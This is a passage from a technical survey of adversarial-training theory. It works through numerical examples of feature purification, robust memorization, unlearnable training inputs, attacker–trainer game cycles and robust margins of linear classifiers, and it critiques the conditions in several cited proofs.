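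In the best case, where features lie on the coordinate axes and d^c₀ is ignored, the radius for k = 100 is 0.00032. A signal has size 0.1, which is 316 times as large. For general k, the signal is k^1.25 times as large as the radius.

Much of that gap comes from the network rather than the proof. A network that adds up votes can't tolerate a budget above about 1/k, or 0.01 in the example, because the attacker can reduce every vote slightly at once. The guarantee is still a factor of about 32 below what a network without any mixture would withstand. A different classifier could tolerate more by rounding every entry of z to the nearest of −0.1, 0 and 0.1 before counting the votes. This recovers z exactly for any budget below 0.05, half the signal size, but only because the example has no noise and one signal strength. The network in the theorem doesn't do this rounding.

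The mixture makes the network from standard training fail at a radius of around 1/k², so Theorem F.4 shows an improvement over standard training only if ‖M‖_∞·d^c₀ is below about k^0.25. For k = 100, that limit is 3.2, and spreading each feature evenly over nine coordinates gives ‖M‖_∞ = 3. With c₀ = 0.05, the factor d^c₀ alone reduces the guaranteed radius from 0.00032 to 0.0002, which is where the contaminated network in the example fails. The separation therefore holds for large d and k and concentrated features, but the formula alone gives no reason to expect it at ordinary sizes. Li and Li define each feature to lie on its own axis, which is also the most favourable case here.

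### From a gradient attack to all perturbations

Training against one crude attack can give a guarantee against all attacks, even though networks trained with FGSM sometimes fail against PGD. The proof bounds the weights. Training against the attack shrinks their harmful part, and the final guarantee follows from this bound without referring to the attack.

The l-infinity version of the proof splits each filter into its learned feature and a leftover r_i. A perturbation of l-infinity size at most ε can change the filter's response through the leftover by at most ε‖r_i‖₁, so the proof tracks the leftover's l1 norm through training and shows that it becomes small. In the example, the leftover has 10,000 entries of 0.01, which gives an l1 norm of 100. With 100 active filters, the leftovers can together shift the score by at most 100·ε·‖r_i‖₁. At ε = 0.00032, keeping this below 1 requires an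 l1 norm below about 32, or k^0.75 in general. By this rough estimate, the leftover has to shrink noticeably for Theorem F.4, but it doesn't have to disappear.

The l2 norm would be the wrong quantity to track, because a leftover spread thinly over many coordinates can have a small l2 norm and still have a large l1 norm.

FGM reliably exposes the leftover while it is still large, again because of the thresholds. A dense perturbation within the budget changes each response by much less than the distance to the threshold, so nearly all the active filters stay active and the inactive ones stay inactive. The score is then almost linear in the perturbation, so FGM, which follows the gradient, is close to optimal, and an attack with more steps would find much the same direction. In the patch model, by contrast, the training attack misses the rival class's features altogether because the filters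 that detect them are inactive on the unperturbed input.

Allen-Zhu and Li also start from much smaller random weights than the patch paper specifies, so the initial weights don't leave a large dense component of their own after training.

### Why simpler models fail

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a lower bound, which shows that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the neural tangent kernel of the same network cannot defend against perturbations of this radius, no matter how they are trained. These models fail because they can't set weak signals to zero while leaving strong ones unchanged.

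A linear classifier must give weight to all 10,000 features because the label depends on all of them. The 9,900 features absent from an input contribute nothing until the attacker adds 0.0001 to each. Together, they then contribute as much as the 100 present features typically do.

A cubic polynomial shrinks small perturbations, but it also changes the relative weight of the real signals. If the model adds up the cubes of the hidden entries, a perturbation of 0.001 to an absent feature contributes only 0.000000001. But a signal of strength 1, which should count ten times as much as a signal of 0.1, now counts a thousand times as much. To suppress the perturbations and keep the signals in proportion, the function applied to each entry must be flat near zero and close to a straight line from 1/√k to 1. As k grows, a polynomial of fixed degree can't bend sharply enough to do this, because if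 it follows the line closely over most of the range, it follows it near zero too.

The tangent kernel has thresholds, but their positions depend on the random initial filters. Each of these filters responds to a mixture of all the features, so its activation gives almost no information about whether any particular feature is present. Training can only change how the model uses these fixed on-off patterns. A filter has to move towards a single feature before its threshold can detect whether that feature is present, and lazy training doesn't move it. Beyond showing that one proof technique is inadequate, the lower bound therefore identifies a task in which robustness requires feature learning but ordinary accuracy does not, since the linear classifier in the example classifies every unperturbed input correctly.

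### Cosines in AlexNet and ResNet

Real networks have no matrix M to compare their filters with, so Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea by measuring how far filters turn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet networks on CIFAR-10 with standard training, then continued with adversarial training from the resulting weights. Purification predicts a particular pattern of cosines between a filter's directions at different times:

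- a low cosine, such as 0.2 or less, between the random start and either trained version;
- a high cosine, such as 0.8 or more, between the same filter after standard and after adversarial training;
- a low cosine between different filters.

The paper's measurements fit this pattern for most filters: standard training rotates a filter a long way, and adversarial training then rotates it only a little further. A later version of the paper adds experiments in which low-rank updates to the weights are enough for adversarial training. This fits the theory fairly well, because every filter in the example contains the same mixture, and removing it from all of them is a rank-one change.

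I would rely more on the low-rank result than on the cosines, if only because continuing from trained weights makes a high cosine likely whatever the mechanism.

The cosines still show that these networks become more robust with only a modest change to most filters. They don't establish that the part removed was a dense mixture. In deeper layers, a filter's input also changes when the layers below it change, so a filter can detect something different even if its direction stays the same.

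### Purifying features or switching between them

Allen-Zhu and Li's principle is that adversarial training mostly cleans up the features that standard training has already found, rather than learning new robust features or discarding non-robust ones. In the patch model of Li and Li, standard training ends with filters along v and adversarial training ends with filters along u, so the cosine between the two sets of filters would be close to 0. Under purification, the cosine is about 0.71 in the example above. It tends to 1 under the theorem's assumptions, because k stays below √d and the mixture's length shrinks relative to the feature's.

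The two theorems don't conflict, because they assume different data and different attack budgets. Li and Li's budget exceeds β, so the attacker can erase the weaker feature, and a robust network has to rely on something else. In the sparse-coding model, the budget is far below the strength of any feature, so every feature survives the attack and the network has nothing else to switch to. Li and Li describe purification as an account of binary classification with sparse coding and their own setting as multi-class and more like images, and they don't present their result as a refutation.

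The starting point also differs. Switching in the patch model relies on the attack stopping the weight on v from growing while it is still small. If adversarial training started from the standard-trained network instead, the filters would already lie along v. The attack would erase v from the non-robust-feature patches, so the filters would not respond to those patches and would receive no update from them. Those patches would therefore leave the large weights on v in place, and an attacker could exploit them. By this reading of the equations, the patch model predicts little purification of an already trained network, which is the case the AlexNet and ResNet experiments examined.

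The dense direction M_1 + … + M_d is itself a non-robust feature, because it correlates with the label and an attacker can reverse that correlation with a tiny change to each coordinate. It is spread over many hidden entries, much as v is spread over many patches. In both models, adversarial training suppresses a signal that is weak in each place but present in many. Once that signal is gone, the filter already contains the robust feature in the sparse-coding model but still has to learn it in the patch model. Photographs could easily contain both kinds of signal, in which case a network might purify some filters and redirect others.

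## When adversarial training memorizes noise or does not settle

In the proofs that adversarial training works, the attack weakens the robust feature but leaves enough of it for gradient descent to find. If the attack budget leaves almost no signal, or if a few training inputs carry a signal that the network can't represent, training can memorize the random noise in individual inputs instead. Training can also fail when the trainer refits the classifier completely after every attack, because the weights may never settle even though a robust classifier exists.

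### When the attack leaves almost no signal

In their paper on robust overfitting, Li and Li use simpler patch data than in Theorem 4.4. The data have two classes, y = ±1, and no non-robust feature. One patch of each input holds αy·u, and the other patches hold Gaussian noise orthogonal to u, with standard deviation σ_n in each coordinate. The network cubes each filter's response to each patch and sums the results.

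The training loss is a weighted average of the loss on the original inputs and the loss on attacked ones. The training attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along u, so the best attack reduces α to α − ε. The main conditions are:

- *Signal and noise:* α exceeds σ_n√d, the typical length of a noise vector, by some power of d.
- *Budget:* ε = α·(1 − 1/(√d·polylog d)), so the attack leaves at most about α/√d. At d = 10,000 that is 1% of the signal.
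- *Width:* the number of filters is proportional to the number of training inputs N, which is polynomial in d.
- *Initial weights:* their standard deviation σ_0 is polylog(d)/√d.

Theorem 5.9 shows that adversarial training can lead to robust memorization. After polynomially many steps, with high probability, the ordinary test error and the robust training error both tend to zero, while the robust test error is at least 1/2 − o(1).

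The proof divides training into three stages. Suppose, for example, that α = 10, ε = 9.9, the initial weights are about 0.01, and there are 20 training inputs, each with one noise patch of length 3.

1. *The filters learn the signal from the original inputs.* Let A again be a filter's component along u. It grows until the response αA is about 1, which happens at A = 0.1.
2. *The growth of A nearly stops.* The loss on the original inputs is now falling, so they push A up less and less. But the same filter responds to an attacked signal with only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the cube of that is 0.000001. On attacked inputs the network is still guessing.
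3. *The filters memorize the noise.* The attacked inputs still have a high loss, and gradient descent can reduce it much faster through their noise than through what remains of the signal.

In the third stage, the responses to the signal and to the noise again grow in proportion to their squares. For attacked inputs, the rate constant is (α − ε)² = 0.01 for the signal response. For the response to an input's own noise, it is the squared noise length divided by N, which is 9/20 = 0.45. The signal response starts this stage at 0.01 and the noise response at about 0.03. The time a response needs to grow large is roughly one divided by the product of its rate constant and its starting value, which gives 10,000 for the signal and 74 for the noise. When the noise responses reach about 1, the loss on the attacked inputs also falls, and little is left to make A grow.

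The noise rate contains 1/N because each noise vector occurs in only one input, whereas all inputs share u. In this example the signal would win with more than about 2,700 training inputs. (That estimate ignores the overlaps between noise vectors, which matter more as N grows.)

A fresh test input contains none of the memorized noise. The filters respond weakly and in a random direction to the input's own noise, but the attacked signal is even weaker, so the prediction is close to random.

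### Which attacker the memorizing network resists

The memorizing network is robust on its training inputs only against the attack used in training. Li and Li define robust training error over every perturbation within the budget, but their proof bounds the loss only on inputs that the restricted attacker produces. An attacker who can also change the noise patches can reverse the memorized noise. In the example, with a Euclidean budget of 9.9, reversing a noise vector of length 3 takes a perturbation of length 6. The remaining budget is enough to reduce the signal from 10 to about 2.1. The noise then contributes about −1 to the score and the signal about 0.01, so the network misclassifies the training input.

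An unrestricted attacker would defeat every classifier at this budget, at least if the signal's position varies between inputs. Two inputs of opposite classes with signals in different patches are only about √2·α apart, so moving each by a Euclidean distance of 0.71α can make them identical. Li and Li's claim that their classes are far enough apart because ε is below α holds only if the signal is always in the same patch.

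The bound on robust test error holds even against the restricted attacker. A network with one filter along u would resist that attacker perfectly, because α − ε is still positive and the noise is orthogonal to u. Training fails to find this network, so the theorem describes a failure of gradient descent.

This result differs from Theorem 4.4 in how much of the robust feature is assumed to survive the attack. In Theorem 4.4, α ≫ ε leaves nearly all of it, while here only a fraction of about 1/√d is left. The stated conditions are slightly too broad, though. They allow α = d^0.9 and σ_n = d^(−0.9), which gives a surviving signal of about d^0.4 and a noise length of only d^(−0.4). The signal should dominate in this case, and a step in the proof rules the case out by requiring (α − ε)³ to be much smaller than σ_n²d.

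In Li and Li's simulation, with d = 100 and 20 training inputs, the network reached 98.5% accuracy on unperturbed test inputs and 100% on attacked training inputs, but only 17.5% on attacked test inputs. They set ε = α = 10, which erases the signal completely. Erasing the signal alone should reduce accuracy to about 50%, so the test attack, standard PGD, presumably exploited the noise patch too.

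### A few inputs with a signal the network cannot represent

Lee and Chung's *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* keeps the single signal patch, the signed cubes and the restricted training attack, but limits the budget to a small constant fraction of α. Adversarial training then succeeds unless the training set contains a few inputs that Lee and Chung call unlearnable. The signal patch in those inputs holds αy·v instead of αy·u. This v is as strong as u, so it is a robust feature, unlike the v in Theorem 4.4. To represent a network with limited capacity, they fix every filter's component along v at zero.

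Their Theorem 4.7 covers two kinds of training set and measures robust test error on learnable inputs only:

- *No unlearnable inputs:* the filters' responses to the training noise stay near their initial size, about σ_0σ_n√d, and the robust test error tends to zero.
- *A few unlearnable inputs:* their number lies between K and (log d)/K for some large constant K. The filters then memorize the noise in at least one of them, and the robust test error is at least 1/2 − o(1).

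At least one filter learns u in both cases, so learning the robust feature doesn't guarantee a robust classifier.

Two time scales explain how this happens. Up to logarithmic factors, the filters learn u after T_0 steps and memorize noise after T_1 steps, where

T_0 = 1/(η·σ_0·α³),

T_1 = N/(η·σ_0·(σ_n√d)³).

The ratio T_1/T_0 is N times the cube of α/(σ_n√d), so a larger training set delays memorization. After T_0, the learnable inputs have low loss and hardly change the weights. If all inputs are learnable, nothing then drives memorization. But the signal patch of an unlearnable input contributes exactly zero to the score, so the input's loss stays near log 2 until the filters fit its noise. Between T_0 and T_1 the network should be robust, which would explain robust overfitting and why early stopping helps.

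The memorized noise matters on new inputs because an attacker can add it to them. Suppose a filter contains the component ξ/(σ_n²d) of a noise vector ξ, which is just enough to make its response to ξ equal 1. The l1 norm of this component is about 0.8/σ_n, so an attacker who changes each coordinate of a patch by ε, following the signs of ξ, shifts the filter's response by about 0.8·ε/σ_n. When ε is much larger than σ_n, this shift overwhelms the response to u. The attacker can shift the response in either direction, so by this calculation the attack should succeed on nearly every input, although the theorem guarantees success on only half.

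### Condition D.5 in full

Lee and Chung summarize the budget condition as σ_n < ε < α. The full list is much stricter. Here m is the number of filters, T the number of training steps, p_un the unlearnable share of the training set, ζ the allowed failure probability, and Λ the logarithm of TdNmP/ζ. (Some of the original logarithms leave out one or two of these factors.)

| | Requirement | Purpose |
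|---|---|---|
| C1 | T ≥ K·N/(η·σ_0·σ_n³·d^1.5) | Training lasts long enough for memorization |
| C2 | d ≥ K·m²P²N²·Λ⁴ | Noise vectors are nearly orthogonal |
| C3 | α ≥ K·σ_n√d·Λ/(N(1 − p_un))^(1/3) | The filters learn u before they memorize noise |
| C4 | σ_0 ≤ min{1/((mP)^(2/3)·σ_n√d), 1/(α·m^(2/3)), 1/(σ_n·m²·√P·d)}/(KΛ) | Initial weights are small |
| C5 | η ≤ min{1/(α³σ_0), 1/(σ_n²d), 1/α²}/(KΛ) | Steps don't overshoot |
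| C6 | K·σ_n·m·√P·Λ ≤ ε < min{α, 1/(m·σ_0·d)}/K | Budget |
| C7 | K/N ≤ p_un ≤ (log d)/(KN), and N ≥ K·mP·Λ | A few unlearnable inputs (replaced by p_un = 0 in the learnable-only case) |
| C8 | K·log(NP/ζ) ≤ m ≤ K·(log d)^K, and 2 ≤ P ≤ K | Few filters, and a bounded number of patches |
| C9 | Teacher's margin ≥ K·d | Used only for distillation |

C3 is the condition T_0 < T_1 rewritten with a logarithmic safety factor. It allows the signal to be weaker than the noise vector if there are enough training inputs. But C2 requires the number of training inputs, N, to be well below √d. Even if a patch were a whole CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 coordinates, C2 would allow at most 55 training inputs before counting its other factors.

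The failure case needs the lower limit in C6 because an attacker can exploit memorized noise only if ε is large compared with σ_n. The success case does not obviously need it. The upper limit combines two restrictions. One keeps ε below a fraction of α, and the other deals with the random initial weights, which were a problem in the proof of Theorem 4.4. In the success case, the part of a filter orthogonal to u has an l1 norm of at most 3σ_0d, so an attacker can use it to shift a response by at most 3εσ_0d, which C6 makes small. The third term in C4 ensures that some budget satisfies both limits in C6.

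Lee and Chung ran a simulation with d = 100, N = 200, P = 4, m = 80, α = 5, σ_n = 0.4 and ε = 0.5. As the share of unlearnable inputs rose, robust training accuracy still reached 100% but robust test accuracy collapsed, as the theorem predicts. These values satisfy the summary condition σ_n < ε < α but not the full condition, because C2 would require d to be above four billion even with K and Λ set to 1. The simulation suggests that the mechanism also operates far outside the range the proof covers.

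### An attacker who changes every patch

Although the training attack is restricted, Theorem 4.7 promises robustness against every l-infinity perturbation on test inputs. The earlier patch count therefore applies: if an attacker pushes the u coordinate of every patch towards the wrong class, a network with filters along u survives only if

(α − ε)³ > (P − 1)·ε³, or equivalently ε < α/(1 + (P − 1)^(1/3)).

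With P = 9 patches, the limit on ε is α/3. For example, if α = 6 and ε = 2.5, the signal patch contributes 3.5³ ≈ 43 and the other eight contribute −8 × 2.5³ = −125, so the network fails. It fails even though this budget satisfies ε < α and is below α/2, where some classifier is still robust.

The printed proof leaves this attack out because its bound on the effect of the noise patches includes only the part of each filter orthogonal to u, which omits the shift of ε·A in each of those patches. The full Condition D.5 repairs the gap. C6 gives α > Kε, and C8 gives P ≤ K, so α − ε is more than (P − 1)·ε and its cube is more than (P − 1)·ε³. The remaining cross terms are small if K is large. So the success case appears sound under the full condition but not under its summary.

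Theorem 4.4 cannot be repaired this way because its density condition requires the number of patches, P, to grow. Lee and Chung's model has no second feature that must dominate under standard training, so P can stay bounded. Their activation also remains cubic for large responses, unlike the smoothed ReLU.

### Unlearnable images in CIFAR-10

To look for unlearnable inputs in real data, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of the same type on CIFAR-10, using six robust training methods with ten random seeds each. They tested each network at the epoch with its best robust test accuracy. A training image counted as unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassified it under ten-step PGD. For ResNet-18, the number of such images among the 50,000 depended heavily on the budget:

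| Budget ε | Unlearnable images |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 |
| 4/255 | 642 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 |

At 8/255, the small network MobileNet-V2 had 8,979 unlearnable images, while the large WRN-34-10 had only 1,559. Lee and Chung conclude that whether an image is unlearnable depends on the network's capacity. That seems plausible, but a larger network may also have memorized more of its training images by its best epoch, which would reduce the count too.

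In their most convincing experiment, they randomly shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 with PGD. The network still fitted nearly all of those images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the same number of learnable labels instead badly damaged robust test accuracy. So the network apparently memorizes the unlearnable images and learns almost nothing general from them. In another experiment, replacing up to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones made robust overfitting progressively worse.

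The paper's title refers to a possible remedy, adversarial distillation, in which a student network learns to match the class probabilities given by an already robust teacher network instead of the labels. Theorem 4.8 compares two robust teachers. One can represent v, so it is confident on the unlearnable inputs. Its probabilities are almost identical to the labels, and the student memorizes noise just as before. The other teacher gives both classes a probability of one half on those inputs. The student's loss on them is then lowest at a score of zero, which removes the steady pressure to fit noise. With this teacher, the robust test error tends to zero for training times up to a limit well beyond T_1.

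Lee and Chung's CIFAR-10 results, averaged over five distillation methods, support this. With a teacher that was confident on unlearnable images, the student's robust accuracy fell by 7.23 percentage points between its peak and the end of training. With an uncertain teacher, it fell by only 0.53 points. Final accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was 40.7% with the confident teacher and 50.6% with the uncertain one, even though the confident teacher was itself more robust.

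### Refitting the classifier after every attack

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, prove that adversarial training can fail even without noise or a shortage of data. They treat adversarial training of a linear classifier as a game in which an attacker and a trainer take turns playing best responses. The attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current weights, then the trainer finds the best weights for the perturbed data.

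In their data, the features are independent given the label, and feature j has mean y·μ_j. They call a feature non-robust if ε is at least |μ_j|, because the attacker can move its mean to zero or past it. If the current weight on such a feature is positive, the attacker pushes the feature down until its mean has the wrong sign, so the trainer no longer gives it a positive weight. If the new weight is negative, the attacker pushes the other way.

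The cycle appears in an example with two features and no noise. Let an input of class y be y·(0.9, 0.2), and let ε = 0.5, so only the first feature is robust. The trainer minimises the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y·(w·x)) plus ½‖w‖². For an attacked input y·a whose length is at most 1, the best weights are w = a.

| Round | Input for y = +1 | Weights after refitting | Score under the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|
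| 0 (no attack) | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.4, −0.3) | (0.4, −0.3) | −0.05 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.4, 0.7) | −0.05 |
| 3 | (0.4, −0.3) | (0.4, −0.3) | −0.05 |

From round 1 on, the weights alternate between two values forever. Both classifiers get every unperturbed input right and every attacked input wrong. (The classifier from standard training happens to be robust in this example, and adversarial training ruins it.)

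Yet the game has an equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither player can gain by changing only their own move. The attacker lowers the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 0.2, which gives the input (0.4, 0). The trainer's best response is w = (0.4, 0). Because w puts no weight on the second feature, the attacker can't gain by moving it further. The score under attack is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so this classifier is robust.

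Balcan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium always exists in their game, and that all equilibria have the same weights, which are zero on every non-robust feature. But they also prove that alternating best responses can fail to reach an equilibrium when there are enough non-robust features and the penalty on large weights is strong enough. The trainer can avoid this by substituting the formula for the worst attack, −yε·sign(w), into the loss and minimising that. The resulting weights are also zero on every non-robust feature, and in the example they are (0.4, 0).

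In the example, the classifier becomes robust if each complete refit is replaced by one gradient step with a learning rate η below about 0.76. The step replaces w by (1 − η)·w + η·a, where a is the attacked input for y = +1, so η = 1 gives the complete refit. With η = 0.01, the first weight approaches 0.4, while the second soon stays between −0.003 and 0.007. The second weight never quite settles, but it is too small to matter. Taking k steps per attack is equivalent to taking one step with rate 1 − (1 − η)^k, so many small steps between attack updates can bring the cycle back.

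Balcan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained linear classifiers to distinguish two MNIST digits. With one gradient step per attack, ordinary adversarial training produced classifiers about as robust as those trained with the attack formula in the loss. A second step per attack sharply reduced their robustness, and further steps reduced it more.

Training in Theorem 4.4 avoids the cycle because it takes one small step per attack and the attack starts weak. The weight B on the non-robust feature stalls where the attack is just strong enough to erase that feature. The attacker also erases non-robust features at equilibrium. If the attack overshoots, it doesn't reverse B.

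## Budget conditions in linear models, wide networks and transformers

In the game between attacker and trainer, a feature is worth using only if its mean is larger than the budget. The same comparison determines how robust a linear classifier can be on two Gaussian clusters, where the robust error has an exact formula. Most proofs for more complicated models use a Euclidean budget instead, and converting their guarantees to the l-infinity norm can shrink the guaranteed budget by a factor of √d. Below, ε is an l-infinity budget and ρ is a Euclidean one, regardless of the papers' notation.

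### The robust margin of a linear classifier

Let an input of class y = ±1 be x = yμ + ξ, where μ is a fixed signal vector and ξ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x.

1. Without an attack, the margin y(w·x) is Gaussian with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂.
2. An l-infinity attacker lowers the margin by exactly ε‖w‖₁. A Euclidean attacker does best by moving straight against w, which lowers it by ρ‖w‖₂.
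3. The robust margin therefore has mean w·μ − ε‖w‖₁, and the robust error is

Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂) ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. For a Euclidean attacker, ρ‖w‖₂ replaces ε‖w‖₁. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, derives the Euclidean formula for noise with any covariance.

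The mean robust margin is the sum of w_jμ_j − ε|w_j| over all coordinates. A coordinate can contribute positively only if |μ_j| is above ε, so a linear classifier with a positive margin exists exactly when ε is below the largest |μ_j|. The best weight vector is μ with each coordinate moved towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. If s is the Euclidean length of this vector, the robust error is Φ(−s/σ).

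No other classifier, linear or not, does better. The attacker can shift all inputs of one class by a fixed vector and those of the other class by its negative, leaving the cluster centres only 2s apart. Two Gaussian clusters at that distance overlap, so even the best classifier for them has an error of Φ(−s/σ).

For a Euclidean budget the best weights are simply w = μ, and the robust error is Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − ρ)/σ). The limit is ρ < ‖μ‖₂, however the signal is distributed over the coordinates. Take d = 10,000, σ = 1 and a signal of length 5:

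| | Signal on one axis | Signal spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each nonzero coordinate of μ | 5 | 0.05 |
| Limit on the Euclidean budget | 5 | 5 |
| Limit on the l-infinity budget | 5 | 0.05 |
| l-infinity budget that raises the best error to 0.003% | 1 | 0.01 |

A Euclidean budget of 1 also raises the error to 0.003% in both columns. So an l-infinity budget reduces the margin by the same amount as an equal Euclidean budget if the signal lies on one axis, and by √d = 100 times as much if the signal is spread evenly over all coordinates. These are the extremes, because the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ always lies between 1 and √d.

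### Converting a guarantee from one norm to the other

A perturbation that changes each coordinate by at most ε has a Euclidean length of at most ε√d. A classifier that withstands every perturbation of Euclidean length up to ρ therefore withstands every l-infinity budget up to ρ/√d. Conversely, robustness to an l-infinity budget ε implies robustness only to the Euclidean budget ρ = ε. On CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, a Euclidean guarantee needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover the usual l-infinity budget of ε = 8/255.

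Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, give the conversion factor d^(1/2 − 1/p) for l_p norms with p ≥ 2. The factor is correct, though the inequality printed beside it swaps the two norms. They say that all their proofs carry over once the budget is rescaled. This rescaling is safe for a finished classifier but less obviously valid for a theorem about training, because training with l-infinity attacks uses different perturbations and may produce different weights.

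Kumano writes the Euclidean budget as ε√d, which puts ε on the l-infinity scale. A guarantee at this radius covers every l-infinity attack of size ε. The condition ε√d < ‖μ‖₂ means that ε is below the root-mean-square size of the coordinates of μ. If the signal lies on one axis and d = 10,000, however, this condition is a hundred times stricter than robustness to l-infinity attacks requires.

### Data with a hard margin

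Gaussian clusters overlap, so some error is unavoidable. Mianjy and Arora instead assume that the classes do not overlap, with some unit vector v satisfying y(v·x) ≥ γ for every input. They also assume that inputs have bounded length. Their budget condition is ρ < γ.

A perturbation of length ρ lowers y(v·x) by at most ρ, so perturbed inputs remain linearly separable with a margin of at least γ − ρ, whichever attack produced them. An argument like the classical one for the perceptron then applies, in which every mistake moves the weights towards v. The bound on the number of training steps grows like 1/(γ − ρ)². With γ = 1, raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies this factor by 25.

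That argument controls the loss only under the training attack. To cover all attacks, Mianjy and Arora prove that PGD gets close to the best attack in a number of steps proportional to ρ² divided by the target error. This proof requires PGD to maximise −log(1 + e^z), the usual loss reflected about the origin. Their reason for the change is that the reflected loss is a lower bound on the error, whereas the usual loss is an upper bound.

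With two classes, both losses decrease as the correct label's score z increases, so the same perturbation maximises both. The reflection only affects how fast PGD moves. At z = 10, where the network classifies the input correctly with high confidence, the slope is about 0.00005 for the usual loss and almost 1 for the reflected loss, so plain PGD on the usual loss would barely leave its starting point. Implementations that use only the sign or direction of the gradient don't have this problem.

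Training draws a fresh input at each step, so the theorem bounds test error, but it bounds the full robust test error only in the linear case. For l-infinity perturbations, the linear result covers budgets ε < γ/√d.

### Wide networks and any compatible budget

In *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) give each training input a set of allowed perturbed inputs and require that the sets of two inputs with different labels never overlap. An ordinary perturbation budget meets this condition whenever it is less than half the distance between the closest training inputs of opposite classes. They don't assume a particular norm or data distribution, but they do assume that all inputs, perturbed or not, lie on the unit sphere.

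The networks are in the lazy regime, which allows a short argument:

1. Because the output is almost linear in the weights near their starting point, the loss on any perturbed input is almost convex in them.
2. The attack chooses a new perturbed training set at every step. Results from online learning show that gradient descent does nearly as well on such a sequence as any fixed weights W* near the start, even if an opponent chooses the sequence.
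3. The loss of W* on these inputs can't exceed its worst-case loss over all allowed perturbations. So if some nearby W* is robust, the loss under the training attack becomes small.

This argument works even if the training attack is weak, so it shows only that the average loss under that attack is below a chosen target at the best step of training. This is convergence in the falling-loss sense. If the target is well below 1/n, where n is the number of training inputs, the classifier also resists that attack on every training input. Robustness to all perturbations of the training inputs is guaranteed only if the attack finds the exact worst case. Gao and colleagues list stronger attacks as an open problem, and their theorems do not cover test error.

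For two-layer networks, the width must be at least of order R⁴ divided by the square of the target loss, where R is the distance from the initial weights to W*. R can be exponential in the dimension. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that later work has shown lazy training to be at odds with robustness, and that a robust network near the initial weights need not exist. The two results may not conflict if the width is exponential, but in that case neither offers much reassurance in practice.

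Robust fitting requires some extra capacity. Gao and colleagues prove that a class of models that can robustly fit any n well-separated inputs has a VC dimension (a standard measure of capacity) of at least order nd, whereas fitting the unperturbed inputs requires only about n log n.

The compatible budget can also be far too large for fresh inputs. For example, suppose 100 training inputs are drawn from the clusters above, with the signal spread evenly. Their noise has standard deviation 1 in each of 10,000 coordinates, so even the closest pair from opposite classes will typically differ by more than 4.5 in some coordinate, and budgets up to about 2.3 are compatible with the training set. For fresh inputs, no classifier is robust once ε reaches 0.05. A sufficiently wide network could drive its adversarial training loss to zero at nearly fifty times that budget, but only by using the noise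 in individual inputs.

### Benign overfitting

A classifier can use noise to fit its whole training set, including wrong labels, and still classify new inputs about as well as the wrong labels allow. Researchers call this benign overfitting, and Wang and colleagues prove that it can happen under adversarial training.

The data are again the two clusters, with somewhat more general noise and a small fraction of wrong labels. The network has two layers, and only the first is trained. Symmetric initialisation makes its output zero on every input, so attacks initially have no effect and the first training step uses the original inputs. The update in this step is much larger than the initial weights, so every filter then points roughly along the average of y_i·x_i over the n training inputs, or in the opposite direction.

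A linear classifier with this average as its weight vector w illustrates most of the behavior. Let the signal μ have length 5 and the noise have standard deviation 1 in each coordinate, with d = 10,000 and n = 100. The average is μ plus leftover noise of length √(d/n) = 10, so w has length about 11.2.

On a training input with a wrong label, the input's own noise has weight 1/100 in w, so it adds about 10,000/100 = 100 to the score for the wrong label. The signal in the other inputs lowers that score by about 25, and their noise changes it by around 10 in a random direction. An attack with ρ = 2 lowers it by another 22. The classifier still gives the wrong label, as it was trained to do.

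A fresh input contains no memorized noise to help or harm classification. The signal contributes 25 and the noise has standard deviation 11.2, so the error is about 1.3%. An attack with ρ = 1 raises this to 11%, and one with ρ = 2 raises it to 41%.

So the budget that training can handle differs from the one that carries over to new inputs. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1 has the same two limits:

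- For ρ up to ‖μ‖₂, the robust training loss falls below any chosen target, and the network fits every training label under every allowed perturbation.
- For ρ up to ‖μ‖₂²·√(n/d)/C, where C is a large constant, the robust test error is at most the share of wrong labels plus an exponentially small term.

The second limit comes from the leftover noise in w. The averaged classifier tolerates budgets up to w·μ/‖w‖₂, which is about ‖μ‖₂²·√(n/d) when the leftover noise is longer than the signal. The example gives 25/11.2 ≈ 2.2, against a limit of 5 for the ideal classifier. (The example illustrates the mechanism; its numbers don't satisfy the theorem's constants.)

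The theorem requires d to be at least C times ‖μ‖₂²n, since otherwise the shared signal would outweigh an input's own noise and the network could not fit the wrong labels so easily. This requirement also makes the second limit always a small fraction of ‖μ‖₂. The attack here leaves nearly all of the signal, whereas in the previous section's robust memorization result it leaves only about 1/√d of it.

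Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as staying close to standard training throughout, and their bound on ordinary test error is the same as the known bound for standard training. The theorem is therefore good evidence that adversarial training does no harm here, but not a reason to prefer it.

### When the robust direction differs from the standard one

If the noise is equally strong in every direction and the budget is Euclidean, μ is the best weight vector with or without an attack. Adversarial training can improve on standard training only if something breaks this symmetry, such as noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

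Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise. The best classifier without an attack has weights Σ⁻¹μ, which favour coordinates with little noise. Under a Euclidean attack, the best weights are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ·‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ρ.

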